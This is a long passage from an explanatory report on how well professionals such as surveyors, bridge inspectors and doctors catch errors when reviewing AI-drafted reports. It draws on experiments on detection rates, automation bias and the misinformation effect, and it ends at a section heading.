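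This is nearly right as a claim about the page alone. A lawyer who knows the field may notice that a famous case is missing, and the surveyor may think of the cellar when she reads a paragraph about damp, but both are relying on knowledge that isn't in the draft. A reader without that knowledge has no way to notice the omission, unless the draft has an obvious hole such as a heading with no text under it.

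The claim that the reviewer must redo the work applies less well here. Williams contrasts AI drafting with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts the documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. The set of documents is fixed, so the parties can measure what share of the relevant ones the software found. But a legal brief draws on an open body of law, and nobody has a complete list of what it should mention.

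In this respect a survey with a good field record is closer to the document search than to the brief. The 60 findings are a fixed list, so the surveyor can count that the draft covers 54 of them and gets 52 right without repeating the inspection, which was the laborious part of her work. Williams's argument therefore doesn't hold for findings that are in an independent record.

Comparing a draft with the field record cannot reveal observations that were never recorded. If the surveyor forgot to write down the cellar smell and does not think of it while making her list, only a second visit will recover it, and that does mean redoing the work. RICS asks surveyors to consider "any contextual factors that the system may have missed". If the surveyor also failed to record those factors, she can follow this instruction only from memory.

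The record may also not be independent, because software may have helped produce it. If she dictates her findings and the speech-recognition software drops the sentence about the damp reading in the rear bedroom, the reading will be missing from both the transcript and the draft, and the comparison will show that they agree. The same thing can happen when an AI tool captions the photographs or condenses rough notes into a list of findings. If her notes had 60 items and the list has 54, she might tick off all 54 without noticing that any were missing.

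The remedy is to compare the draft with the original records that no AI tool has processed: the audio, the uncaptioned photographs, the readings stored in the meter, and the handwritten notes. This takes longer, and some products delete the audio. If only the transcript survives, a reviewer can check the summary against it but can't check the transcription itself.

Automated checks have the same weakness if a program decides what to look for. *OmitEHR* describes a system that picks out the important information in a patient's record and then tests whether the summary covers it. If the system doesn't pick out a fact, it can't detect that the summary omits it.

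Williams lists five options for a lawyer when checking takes a lot of work: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts she can verify, check everything even if that means redoing it, or check what she can and accept the risk on the rest. A surveyor with thin notes on one room can easily take the third option by writing that room's section herself while she still remembers it and using the software for the rooms with full notes.

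### What 49 bridge inspectors recorded

Researchers can measure how thin and unreliable field records are if enough inspectors look at the same structure. The US Federal Highway Administration did this for road bridges in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001), long before AI drafting. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies worked through ten tasks at seven bridges, using the same instructions and tools. Observers recorded what the inspectors looked at.

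Six tasks were routine inspections. The inspectors rated the deck, the superstructure (the beams or arch that carry the deck) and the substructure (the supports underneath) from 0 to 9. An 8 means "no problems noted" and a 7 means "some minor problems". FHWA specialists set a reference rating for each element.

On average, inspectors gave each element between four and five different ratings. On one deck with a reference rating of 4, the ratings ranged from 2 to 7. If the reference ratings are correct, 42% of the individual ratings were correct and 89% were within one point of the reference.

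The reference ratings could be wrong too, so FHWA also calculated the largest share of inspectors' ratings that could be correct, whatever the true ratings were. That share was 52%, which assumes that the most common rating for each element was the true one. FHWA predicted from the spread in the sample that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating poor elements too high and good ones too low.

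The written notes are more relevant to AI drafts. Across the six bridges, FHWA chose 20 defects that it expected inspectors to write down, and counted how many inspectors noted each one. On one bridge, the parapets had deteriorated so badly that anyone approaching could see the damage. The observers recorded that every inspector examined both parapets, yet only 76% noted the damage. On two other bridges, 24% and 33% of inspectors noted damage from vehicle collisions.

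Those inspectors probably saw the parapets and did not write them down, although some may have looked without noticing them. If software had drafted reports from their notes, about a quarter of the drafts would have had no information about the parapets, and a two-way comparison with the notes would not have revealed the omission.

Inspectors also tended to rely on either written notes or photographs, but not both. If a surveyor mostly takes photographs, a tool such as SurveyorSuite, whose language model works from the typed notes alone, gets a poor record of even a thorough inspection. FHWA also found that inspectors who took few notes on routine inspections tended to report fewer defects on detailed ones, so a short record may be a sign that the inspector saw less.

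Two tasks were in-depth inspections, which agencies sometimes order specifically to find small defects. Inspectors examined welded details with small crack indications more than 300 times and correctly identified the indications 12 times. Those 12 identifications came from seven of the 44 inspectors who completed the task.

In another task, teams surveyed a concrete deck for delamination, where layers of concrete have separated and sound hollow when struck. FHWA had found that about 19% of the deck was delaminated. The teams' average was 13%, and only five of 22 teams came within five percentage points of FHWA's figure. They disagreed even more about where the damage was, since the areas that at least one team mapped as delaminated covered 69% of the deck. FHWA notes that the teams could not mark the deck and drew on unlined paper, which may have made their maps less accurate.

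These results limit what a comparison can establish. If a draft agrees with the record, the surveyor knows that the software reported her observations faithfully, but the report may still be wrong about the house. If the two conflict, a second visit will settle only some questions. It will show which gutter is cracked, but one of the 37 inspectors going back to look for a fine crack in a weld would probably have missed it again, so the engineer needs a different method or a different inspector.

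Ratings need separate treatment because the report is supposed to give the signing inspector's judgement. If the inspector chose 5 and the software wrote 6, the draft is wrong regardless of the bridge's condition. If competent inspectors can honestly differ by a point, a colleague who would have chosen 6 has not shown that the inspector's 5 is wrong, and there may be no way to settle the disagreement.

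The study is 25 years old, its inspectors worked under time limits, and some lacked the access equipment they would normally have used. Many defects in a house are easier to see than a crack in a weld, but the parapets were also easy to see.

### When a full check is worth the time

Checking 60 findings and 55 statements takes time that the software was supposed to save. Whether it is worth doing depends on the probability that the draft contains an error, the cost of checking, and the cost of an error that reaches the client. If nobody checks, the expected cost is the probability of an error multiplied by the cost of an escaped one. If a full check catches everything and corrections cost little, the cost is the checking time. A full check therefore pays when

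probability of an error > cost of checking ÷ cost of an escaped error.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) used this rule in an experiment on financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. Looking up one figure took three minutes, so a full check took 27. A wrong figure that reached the client wasted ten hours, or 600 minutes, so the threshold was 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

The drafters and reviewers in this experiment were both AI systems, and the reviewers' instructions included the costs. The experiment therefore shows how one model follows such a rule and gives no direct evidence about people. When reviewers were told that 2% of drafts contained an error, they checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost almost the same, they checked every figure in 54% of reviews. From 10% upwards, they did so in every review.

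The rule depends on an accurate estimate of how likely a draft is to contain an error. When 30% of the drafts contained an error but the reviewer was told 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the reviewer was told the true rate, no wrong figures reached the client. Understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an expected 135 minutes to errors that reached the client. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so all the errors that reached the client came from lines nobody had looked up.

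A surveyor's check is less reliable than that, which raises the threshold. If a check finds only a fraction of the errors, the cost of checking must also be divided by that fraction. At Lijo's prices, a reviewer who finds one-third of omissions should check for them when the probability of an omission exceeds 27 ÷ (600 × 1/3), or 13.5%. A method that found two-thirds would lower the threshold to 6.75%, so a low detection rate is a reason to improve the method as well as to check more carefully.

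Lijo's drafts had at most one error, but the invented survey has nine, so for the survey the expected number of errors caught matters more than the chance of having any. If each of the 115 comparisons takes half a minute, the two passes take about 58 minutes and catch four errors on average. The check saves time if an escaped error would take more than about 14 minutes to deal with, and a call from an unhappy buyer could take longer than that. If she expected to catch only one error in every ten drafts, the threshold would rise to about 575 minutes.

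The probability that a draft contains an error has to be estimated from drafts that somebody has checked in full. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a checker needs a run of about 3 ÷ p drafts without an error. For a threshold of 4.5%, Lijo puts that at about 67 drafts of the same kind. The same arithmetic applies to a firm that relies on a dip sample, a random selection of finished reports that it checks in full. The published medical error rates do not meet this standard. Of the UC Davis drafts, 5.3% had a potentially serious error, which is above Lijo's threshold even before counting lesser errors.

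Checking part of a draft helps somewhat when a full check isn't possible. Lijo's reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup and 48% with three, because it chose suspicious figures more often than random selection would. A surveyor short of time could start with what the draft says about the parts of the property she could not inspect, then check the measurements and locations, and then the findings that would cost the buyer most if the draft left them out.

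A related calculation helps decide whether to use the software at all. If a tool saves 18 minutes per report but lets through three extra errors per hundred reports, it saves time overall only if each missed error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. Lijo applies this calculation to an earlier experiment in which human consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those who also received an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than colleagues without the tool, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The tool was therefore worth using only if somebody could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

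In all these calculations, the person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one who bears the loss. The surveyor spends the 58 minutes checking, but the buyer pays for the damp wall if she misses it. If she counts only what an error would cost her, the threshold for checking rises and she will stop well before the buyer would want her to.

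## How many errors reviewers catch in experiments

The calculations for the surveyor's draft assumed that she catches two-thirds of the commission errors and one-third of the omissions, but both rates were guesses. Most measured rates come from experiments with planted errors.

Published error-detection rates range from about a third to more than nine-tenths. The experiments differ in what reviewers could check a draft against and in what they were asked to do. Some reviewers had to look for errors, while others had to send a reply or sign a report.

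### With the scan on the screen

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran a pilot in which radiologists corrected drafts with the scan open. One board-certified radiologist and two residents (doctors still training in the speciality) reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from an AI draft and others from a standard template that describes a normal chest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts by adding the findings from each scan's original report to the template, so no software had interpreted the scans. In half the cases, GPT-4 also added one to three errors, such as a false abnormality or a missing one.

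The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI draft. An independent radiologist who read the signed reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in those that began as AI drafts, compared with 0.38 in those that began as templates.

The pilot is too small to show that drafts do no harm, even if they save time. The groups had 30 and 29 reports, so the averages come to about eight significant errors in total with drafts and eleven without. If errors occur independently, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.3 to 1.75, meaning the drafts could have cut significant errors by 70% or raised them by 75%.

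Acosta and colleagues also don't report how many of the planted errors remained in the signed reports, so a detection rate can't be calculated. If about half of the 30 drafts had one to three planted errors each, the readers faced roughly 15 to 45. The eight errors in the signed reports could all be planted ones the readers missed, or all be the readers' own misreadings of the scans.

Two features of the pilot make its result harder to apply elsewhere. First, the editing screen highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. Invented abnormalities therefore stood out, but where the draft missed one, the radiologist saw only an ordinary line such as "no consolidation or mass". A survey tool that highlighted amber and red ratings would likewise leave the surveyor's roof void, rated green, unmarked. Second, the pilot compared AI drafts with a normal template, which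 is also prewritten. A radiologist who overlooks something while editing the template leaves a false "normal" in the report, so the pilot can't show how either method compares with writing from scratch.

The time saving also varied between readers. The third reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds with the drafts, although the median fell slightly. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded. They call for a large trial with real AI drafts.

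### With a source text beside the draft

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on a more ordinary task, answering patients' messages. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies to review, edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another had out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

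In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four flawed AI drafts and, on average, missed the errors in two-thirds of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and one caught all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each of the four flawed drafts without changing a word, and at least 13 missed the error in each. So at least four physicians per draft edited the text but left the error in. A firm that treats edits as proof of checking would have counted them as careful reviewers.

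In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 95% found them helpful and 75% thought them safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 17 of the 18 who trusted the drafts had just sent a patient a message with an error in it.

The physicians could check the draft against the child's symptoms in the message. Medical Economics describes those symptoms as textbook signs, yet only five of the 20 physicians caught the mistake. They could not check the vaccination guidance against the message, so they had to rely on what they knew.

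Longer sources make the comparison harder. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the original consultation transcripts and hospital records, highlight what was missing and edit the summaries. The researchers didn't plant any errors because the summaries already had enough. GPT-5 created the answer key by marking the important sentences in each source and identifying which of them the summary left out.

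The clinicians did 38 reviews without software help and found 50.4% of the omissions on average. Individual clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20%. As a group, they removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support. A review took 11.4 minutes.

Those three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and their detection rates were measured against a list of omissions generated by GPT-5. On a separate sample, two clinicians agreed with GPT-5's list nearly as well as they agreed with each other, so the list isn't arbitrary. But three people whose rates range from 20% to 70% are not enough to establish a steady human detection rate.

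Reviewers sometimes catch a much larger share of errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make a sentence nonsensical, so they are probably easier to notice than a fluent paragraph about an examination that never took place.

### With only the text

In several experiments, radiologists proofread finished reports without seeing the scans. Human radiologists, not AI, had written the reports, but the researchers planted kinds of errors that AI drafts also contain.

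In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained a total of 64 planted errors. Each report has a findings section and a conclusion called the impression, and many of the errors made the two disagree. In one example of this type, a bone fragment was beside the left little finger in the findings but beside the right in the impression.

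The best radiologist found 93.8% of the errors and the worst found 35.9%. The share found rose with experience, from 45% for the four residents to 68% for the four attending radiologists (qualified specialists below senior rank) and 81% for the four senior radiologists. Confusions of side are the errors most like the surveyor's north and south gutters. One resident found five of the 18, and one attending radiologist found them all. The fastest reader took 109 seconds per report and the slowest took 193.

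A similar test produced higher detection rates. Applied Radiology's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists’ Performance Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* describes how Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports and gave the reports to six radiologists. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and the others 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review. The fastest radiologist needed only 25.1 seconds per report, so extra time doesn't explain why the group did better than most of Shen's readers. In a third test, cited by Shen and colleagues, human readers caught between 33% and 69% of factual errors in head CT reports. Although the three tests share a basic design, their results range from a third of errors caught to nearly all.

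The doctors in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) checked clinical texts that were either correct or contained one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. They had no transcript or patient to consult, so they had to rely mainly on medical knowledge. In one text, a woman develops stiff, painful hands a few days after a minor respiratory infection and is given methotrexate, when the correct drug is prednisone.

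Two doctors judged 569 of these texts. The first was right about whether a text contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the second 71.6%. These accuracies also give credit for passing a correct text, so they look better than a detection rate would. A reader who answered "error" for every text in the full test set would score 51%, because about half of the texts contain errors.

The doctors scored 65.9% and 66.8% on the harder task of naming the faulty sentence or recognising that there was none. The first doctor scored almost 14 points lower on this task than on the easier one, so in about one text in seven this doctor knew that something was wrong but picked the wrong sentence. If the 569 texts had the same share of errors as the full set, the first doctor found the right sentence in 34% to 73% of the flawed texts and the second in 35% to 91%, depending on how many of their mistakes were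 false alarms.

The *MEDEC* texts taken from real hospital notes also contained clues for readers, because every planted error had to contradict at least two other passages. An error in the surveyor's draft, such as "Timbers dry and sound", may not contradict anything else in the survey.

### The rates side by side

| Experiment | Reviewers | Task | Evidence beside the draft | Errors | Detection rate |
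|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acosta and colleagues | 3 radiology readers | Finish and sign CT reports | The scan | 1 to 3 planted in half the drafts | Not reported |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Edit and send replies | The patient's message | 4 planted in 18 drafts | About 33% |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Mark what is missing, then edit | Transcript or hospital record | The AI's own, listed by GPT-5 | 50.4% of omissions; 47% of unsupported sentences changed |
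| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Find errors | None | 64 planted in 100 reports | 35.9% to 93.8% |
| Gertz and colleagues | 6 radiologists | Find errors | None | 150 planted in 200 reports | 80.0% to 89.3% |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors | Find the error, if any | None | At most 1 per text, 569 texts | Accuracy of 79.6% and 71.6% |

Some of the highest rates in the table are for reviewers who had only the text, although one would expect reviewers with more evidence to catch more errors. This doesn't mean that sources are useless, because the errors were different in every experiment, and a left finger that becomes a right finger three lines later is easier to catch than a missed case of ketoacidosis. None of these experiments gave the same errors to one group with the source and another group without it. A surveyor would need that comparison to know how much her field record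 helps her catch errors.

The reviewers' task may explain more. Shen's and Gertz's radiologists and the *MEDEC* doctors were looking for errors, and about half of what they read contained one. Biro's physicians were answering messages, and 14 of their 18 drafts were fine. A surveyor with a report due is more like Biro's physicians. Ordinary work probably has fewer errors than any of these tests. In 800 routine reports, Shen and colleagues confirmed 117 errors that their software had flagged, or about 15 per 100 reports, compared with 64 per 100 in the test set.

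Researchers can only plant errors they have thought of. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* by collecting 4,480 reports with records of the changes made to them in practice. These records contain real errors, but only ones that somebody noticed and corrected.

The invented survey had nine errors, three of them commissions and six of them omissions. A surveyor who caught a third of them, like Biro's physicians, would sign a report with six left. With the average rates of Bedi's clinicians she would leave

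3 × 0.53 + 6 × 0.496 ≈ 4.6,

if every unsupported sentence they changed came out right. At the rate of Shen's best radiologist, about one error would get through in every two reports. The guess in the earlier calculation left five, near the top of a range that is too wide to plan around.

### Are omissions harder to find?

O'Kane and colleagues share Biro's suspicion that they are, because nothing in the text points to what is missing.

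The experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's message experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Shen's twelve radiologists together found about 62% of the planted omissions and 65% of the other errors. Bedi's clinicians highlighted half of the omissions and rewrote slightly less than half of the unsupported sentences, but these are different tasks, so the two rates may not be directly comparable.

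Each of these comparisons is weak. Biro's is based on four drafts, and Shen's on twelve omissions, some as small as a missing "no" before "fracture". More importantly, in all three experiments the reviewers had the missing information in front of them. In one of Shen's examples, the findings section describes thickened sinus linings but the impression reads "normal study", so a reader can catch the error by comparing the two paragraphs.

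So omissions may be no harder to catch than commission errors when the reader has the missing fact on another page. That is a reason to think the guess of one-third was too low for a surveyor who goes through a numbered list of findings. But none of these experiments tested whether a reviewer can notice an omission from memory, so the results don't apply to the musty cellar, which isn't written down anywhere.

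### When reviewers disagree about what is wrong

Calculating a detection rate requires a list of the actual errors, and professionals would not all write the same list. In Bedi's study, clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review as important and missing, but only 15% of those were on GPT-5's list. Either the clinicians marked far too much or the list was too short, and a reviewer's detection rate depends on which is true.

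Reviewers similarly disagreed about real AI drafts of chest X-ray reports. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) presents a drafting system called MAIRA-X, whose reports three radiologists reviewed along with the original ones. They made 369 distinct corrections to the AI reports, of which 295 (80%) were each made by only one radiologist. They agreed even less often on corrections to the original reports.

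Two or more radiologists agreed on only 20% of those corrections. If every correction was justified, all the errors were equally easy to see, and the radiologists were equally good and worked independently, each of them caught about 19% of the errors. That is a worst case, because some corrections were surely matters of taste. A second reader is worth paying for if most of the corrections made by only one radiologist fix real errors rather than rewrite good sentences to suit that radiologist's taste.

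Reviewers agree fairly well on when to leave a report alone, at least in radiology. Shen's radiologists raised false alarms on 2% to 8% of the reports. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method of scoring radiology reports, four board-certified radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they marked three errors, none of them significant. They marked an average of 4.2 errors in reports with five to seven planted. They therefore missed at least 16% of the planted errors, even assuming that each of those reports had only five and that every error they marked was a planted one.

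The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but of the invented findings they logged, the same radiologists graded 71% as insignificant. This casts doubt on what planted errors measure, since letting a harmless invention through lowers a reviewer's score as much as missing a tumour. A survey could have the same problem, because an invented door chain and an invented working smoke alarm each count as one commission error, though only the invented alarm could lead to a death.

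### What carries over to houses, bridges and police reports

The reviewers in these experiments were all clinicians, not surveyors, engineers, home inspectors or police officers. None of them was checking a draft against something they had gone to see and could no longer look at.

The junior doctors at MedStar, the physicians at UC Davis and the officers in Oklahoma City came closer, since they all checked drafts about their own encounters. But nobody planted errors in these drafts, so there is no way to know how many errors the reviewers missed.

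Some of the medical results probably apply to surveyors too, because they partly reflect how people read, and a surveyor reads a fluent draft with the same kind of attention as a doctor. Trained surveyors are unlikely to catch nearly every error, since trained physicians missed two-thirds even with the patient's own words on the screen. Surveyors should also differ in how many errors they catch, as reviewers did in nearly every experiment that reports results by reviewer, so a firm that knows only its average rate can't tell whether it employs someone who finds 20%. How much a surveyor trusts or edits a draft is also likely to be a poor sign of how carefully they checked it, as it was among Biro's physicians.

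The percentages don't apply directly to professionals checking reports of what they observed themselves, and it isn't clear whether those professionals would catch more errors or fewer. The surveyor has an advantage over most of these reviewers because she inspected the property herself. She knows she never got into the roof void, while the *MEDEC* doctors had never met the patients and had to reason about what was likely.

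However, her report is much longer than a radiology report, which someone can proofread in two or three minutes. She may not see the draft until days after the inspection, when she has begun to mix up the rooms. Her field record also has gaps, while the transcripts and stored scans in these experiments were mostly complete. Those gaps can be large, judging by the bridge inspectors who looked at crumbling parapets without noting them.

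An experiment could measure the effect of these differences. Twenty surveyors might each inspect and take notes on the same test house, whose defects the researchers had already mapped. A drafting tool would write a report from each set of notes, and the researchers would plant six errors in every draft, some of them deleted findings. Half of the surveyors would check the draft with their notes and half from memory, some the next day and some a week later. As each surveyor left the house, the researchers could also ask what they had seen, then use the map to count the defects they saw but never wrote down.

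That would give 120 chances to catch an error. If the surveyors caught half, the margin of uncertainty would be about nine percentage points either way, or somewhat wider because each surveyor's six results are not independent. The study need not be prohibitively expensive, since the Federal Highway Administration brought 49 inspectors to seven bridges. A firm could run a smaller version on its own drafts, provided someone keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any that remain before the report goes to the buyer.

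## Why reviewers accept wrong statements

A reviewer can accept a wrong statement even with the right evidence on the screen. Most of the physicians in Biro's study did so when a draft reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Experienced people who are trying hard make these mistakes too, though carelessness may explain some of them. Reviewers may trust the software over their own observations, come to remember the draft instead of the event, or stop expecting errors because errors have become rare. Most of the evidence comes from people who read medical images or watched films of crimes and accidents, so it is a more reliable guide to the direction of each effect than to its size when someone checks a survey.

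### When the software gives no warning

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, or to stop looking for evidence because the machine has already given an answer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in breast screening. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

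The AI missed 14 cancers. The median reader found 71% of them (ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the AI.

The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points in these cases, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort when the tool failed to highlight the right area. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers probably looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

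False alarms did less harm. The readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases in this group without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although the tool had placed three prompts on the images. The prompts' low suspicion scores (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured the readers.

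All ten readers did the unaided round first, so the design cannot separate the AI's influence from anything else that changed in the six weeks between rounds. With AI, the readers found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, but this could also have happened because they had become less willing to call patients back. AI may well cause that reluctance. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with a high share of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers clear) by 28%, and cut the mean reading time from 21 seconds to 13.

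Another experiment, described in Hall (2025), found no such harm. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI tool. Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change, and with the AI they spent more time looking at the areas that contained lesions. Jessie Gommers's team, which ran the experiment, considers the risk from wrong AI advice relatively low because the tools are usually right, according to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*. Both results can be true because the 2025 figures are averages over a whole set of cases, while the fall to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI had missed. A tool can help on average and still make its users worse at catching its mistakes, which is the purpose of reviewing a draft.

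A green rating in a survey draft may affect the surveyor much as an unmarked mammogram affected these readers.

### Advice before or after one's own judgement

A wrong answer can mislead people as much as a missing warning can. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and each mammogram came with a rating they believed an AI had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

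*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by readers' experience. When the suggested rating was right, all three experience groups chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and his colleagues tested whether it is safer to form a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category, enough to matter but not enough to look absurd. In half of the altered cases the radiologists saw the AI's advice first. In the other half they made their own reading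 first and could revise it after seeing the advice.

The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own reading. When they saw it afterward, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The four-case difference could easily be chance.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. A radiologist who saw the advice first and agreed with it might have made the same mistake alone, so 36.1% probably overstates the AI's influence. The 33.9% includes only readers who had the right answer and gave it up. Some first readings were presumably wrong already, so the share of initially correct readers who changed their answers must have been higher than 33.9%. On this evidence, making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice does little to stop people from abandoning it.

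In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. Those who kept their rating but changed their confidence in it mostly cited trust in the AI. A surveyor who reads in an AI draft that the chimney stack leans "slightly" may likewise become more confident in her own impression without checking the photograph again.

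Experience protects reviewers somewhat, perhaps more against false alarms than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans in which the AI had flagged harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these readings unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23.3% with them. The most experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. Yet the readers who missed so many cancers in the Nottingham eye-tracking study also had long experience. A senior surveyor may therefore be quick to delete an invented defect from a draft but no better than a junior at noticing that a real one is missing.

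All of these tools gave a mark, a score or a category rather than a paragraph. Fluent prose might be harder to doubt, because it can sound more certain than the facts justify. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but its search found no study that tested it directly.

### Remembering the draft instead of the event

A reviewer who doesn't defer to the software can still accept a wrong statement if the draft changes what she remembers. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. People who receive misleading information after an event report the event less accurately.

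Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students slides of a red Datsun that stopped at a junction and then knocked down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. A questionnaire then asked whether another car had passed the Datsun at the sign, and some students' copies named the wrong sign. After a 20-minute break, the students chose which of two slides they had seen. Those whose question had named the right sign chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose question had named the wrong sign and 50% expected from guessing.

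Another of their experiments is closer to reading a draft. Eighty people watched slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph account, supposedly by someone who had studied the slides for much longer. The account changed some details, such as turning a pair of skis against a tree into a shovel. People chose the correct picture 70.8% of the time when the account had not mentioned the detail and 55.3% when it had given a false one.

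Timing mattered as well. In an experiment with 648 students, those given the false detail straight after the slides later chose the correct sign 46% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those given it just before the test, up to a week after the slides. The students given it late were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A surveyor who opens the draft several days after the inspection is in a similar position, because her memory has faded by the time she reads it. But she was at least looking for defects, whereas nobody had told the students to watch the road signs.

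One explanation is source confusion. People often remember a detail but not where they got it, so they may later believe they saw something they only read. The surveyor might read "timbers dry and sound" and a month later tell the buyer that she remembers seeing them. Another explanation is that people repeat what they have read because they assume the text is more reliable than their own memory, or because they think the experimenter wants them to.

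Both explanations seem to be partly right. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated the road-sign experiment online with a video and misleading statements from supposed fellow witnesses. When they let participants bet points on their answers and choose among four options, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Loftus co-authored this replication, but the evidence for the effect does not come from her work alone. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with about 59,000 participants and estimates the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations, which is substantial, though results varied widely between studies.

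Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested the effect with a chatbot. Two hundred people watched a silent security-camera video of a shop robbery. Some then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, such as one that implied the robbers had come by car when they had walked. One group answered on a form, another answered a scripted chatbot, and a third answered a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each reply. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group reported as true.

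| Before the memory test | False memories the same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues instructed the commenting chatbot to confirm false details and elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have". The participant later reported seeing the tattoo. A drafting tool has no such instructions, so the 36.4% probably overstates the effect of an ordinary draft. The gap between the chatbot group and the group that answered no questions also shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 in a week, because the second group's memories became less accurate even without a chatbot.

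Still, a draft has some of the chatbot's authority. It is typed and detailed, and the surveyor knows it came from her own notes, so she may reasonably doubt her memory if the two conflict.

### Whether to write before reading

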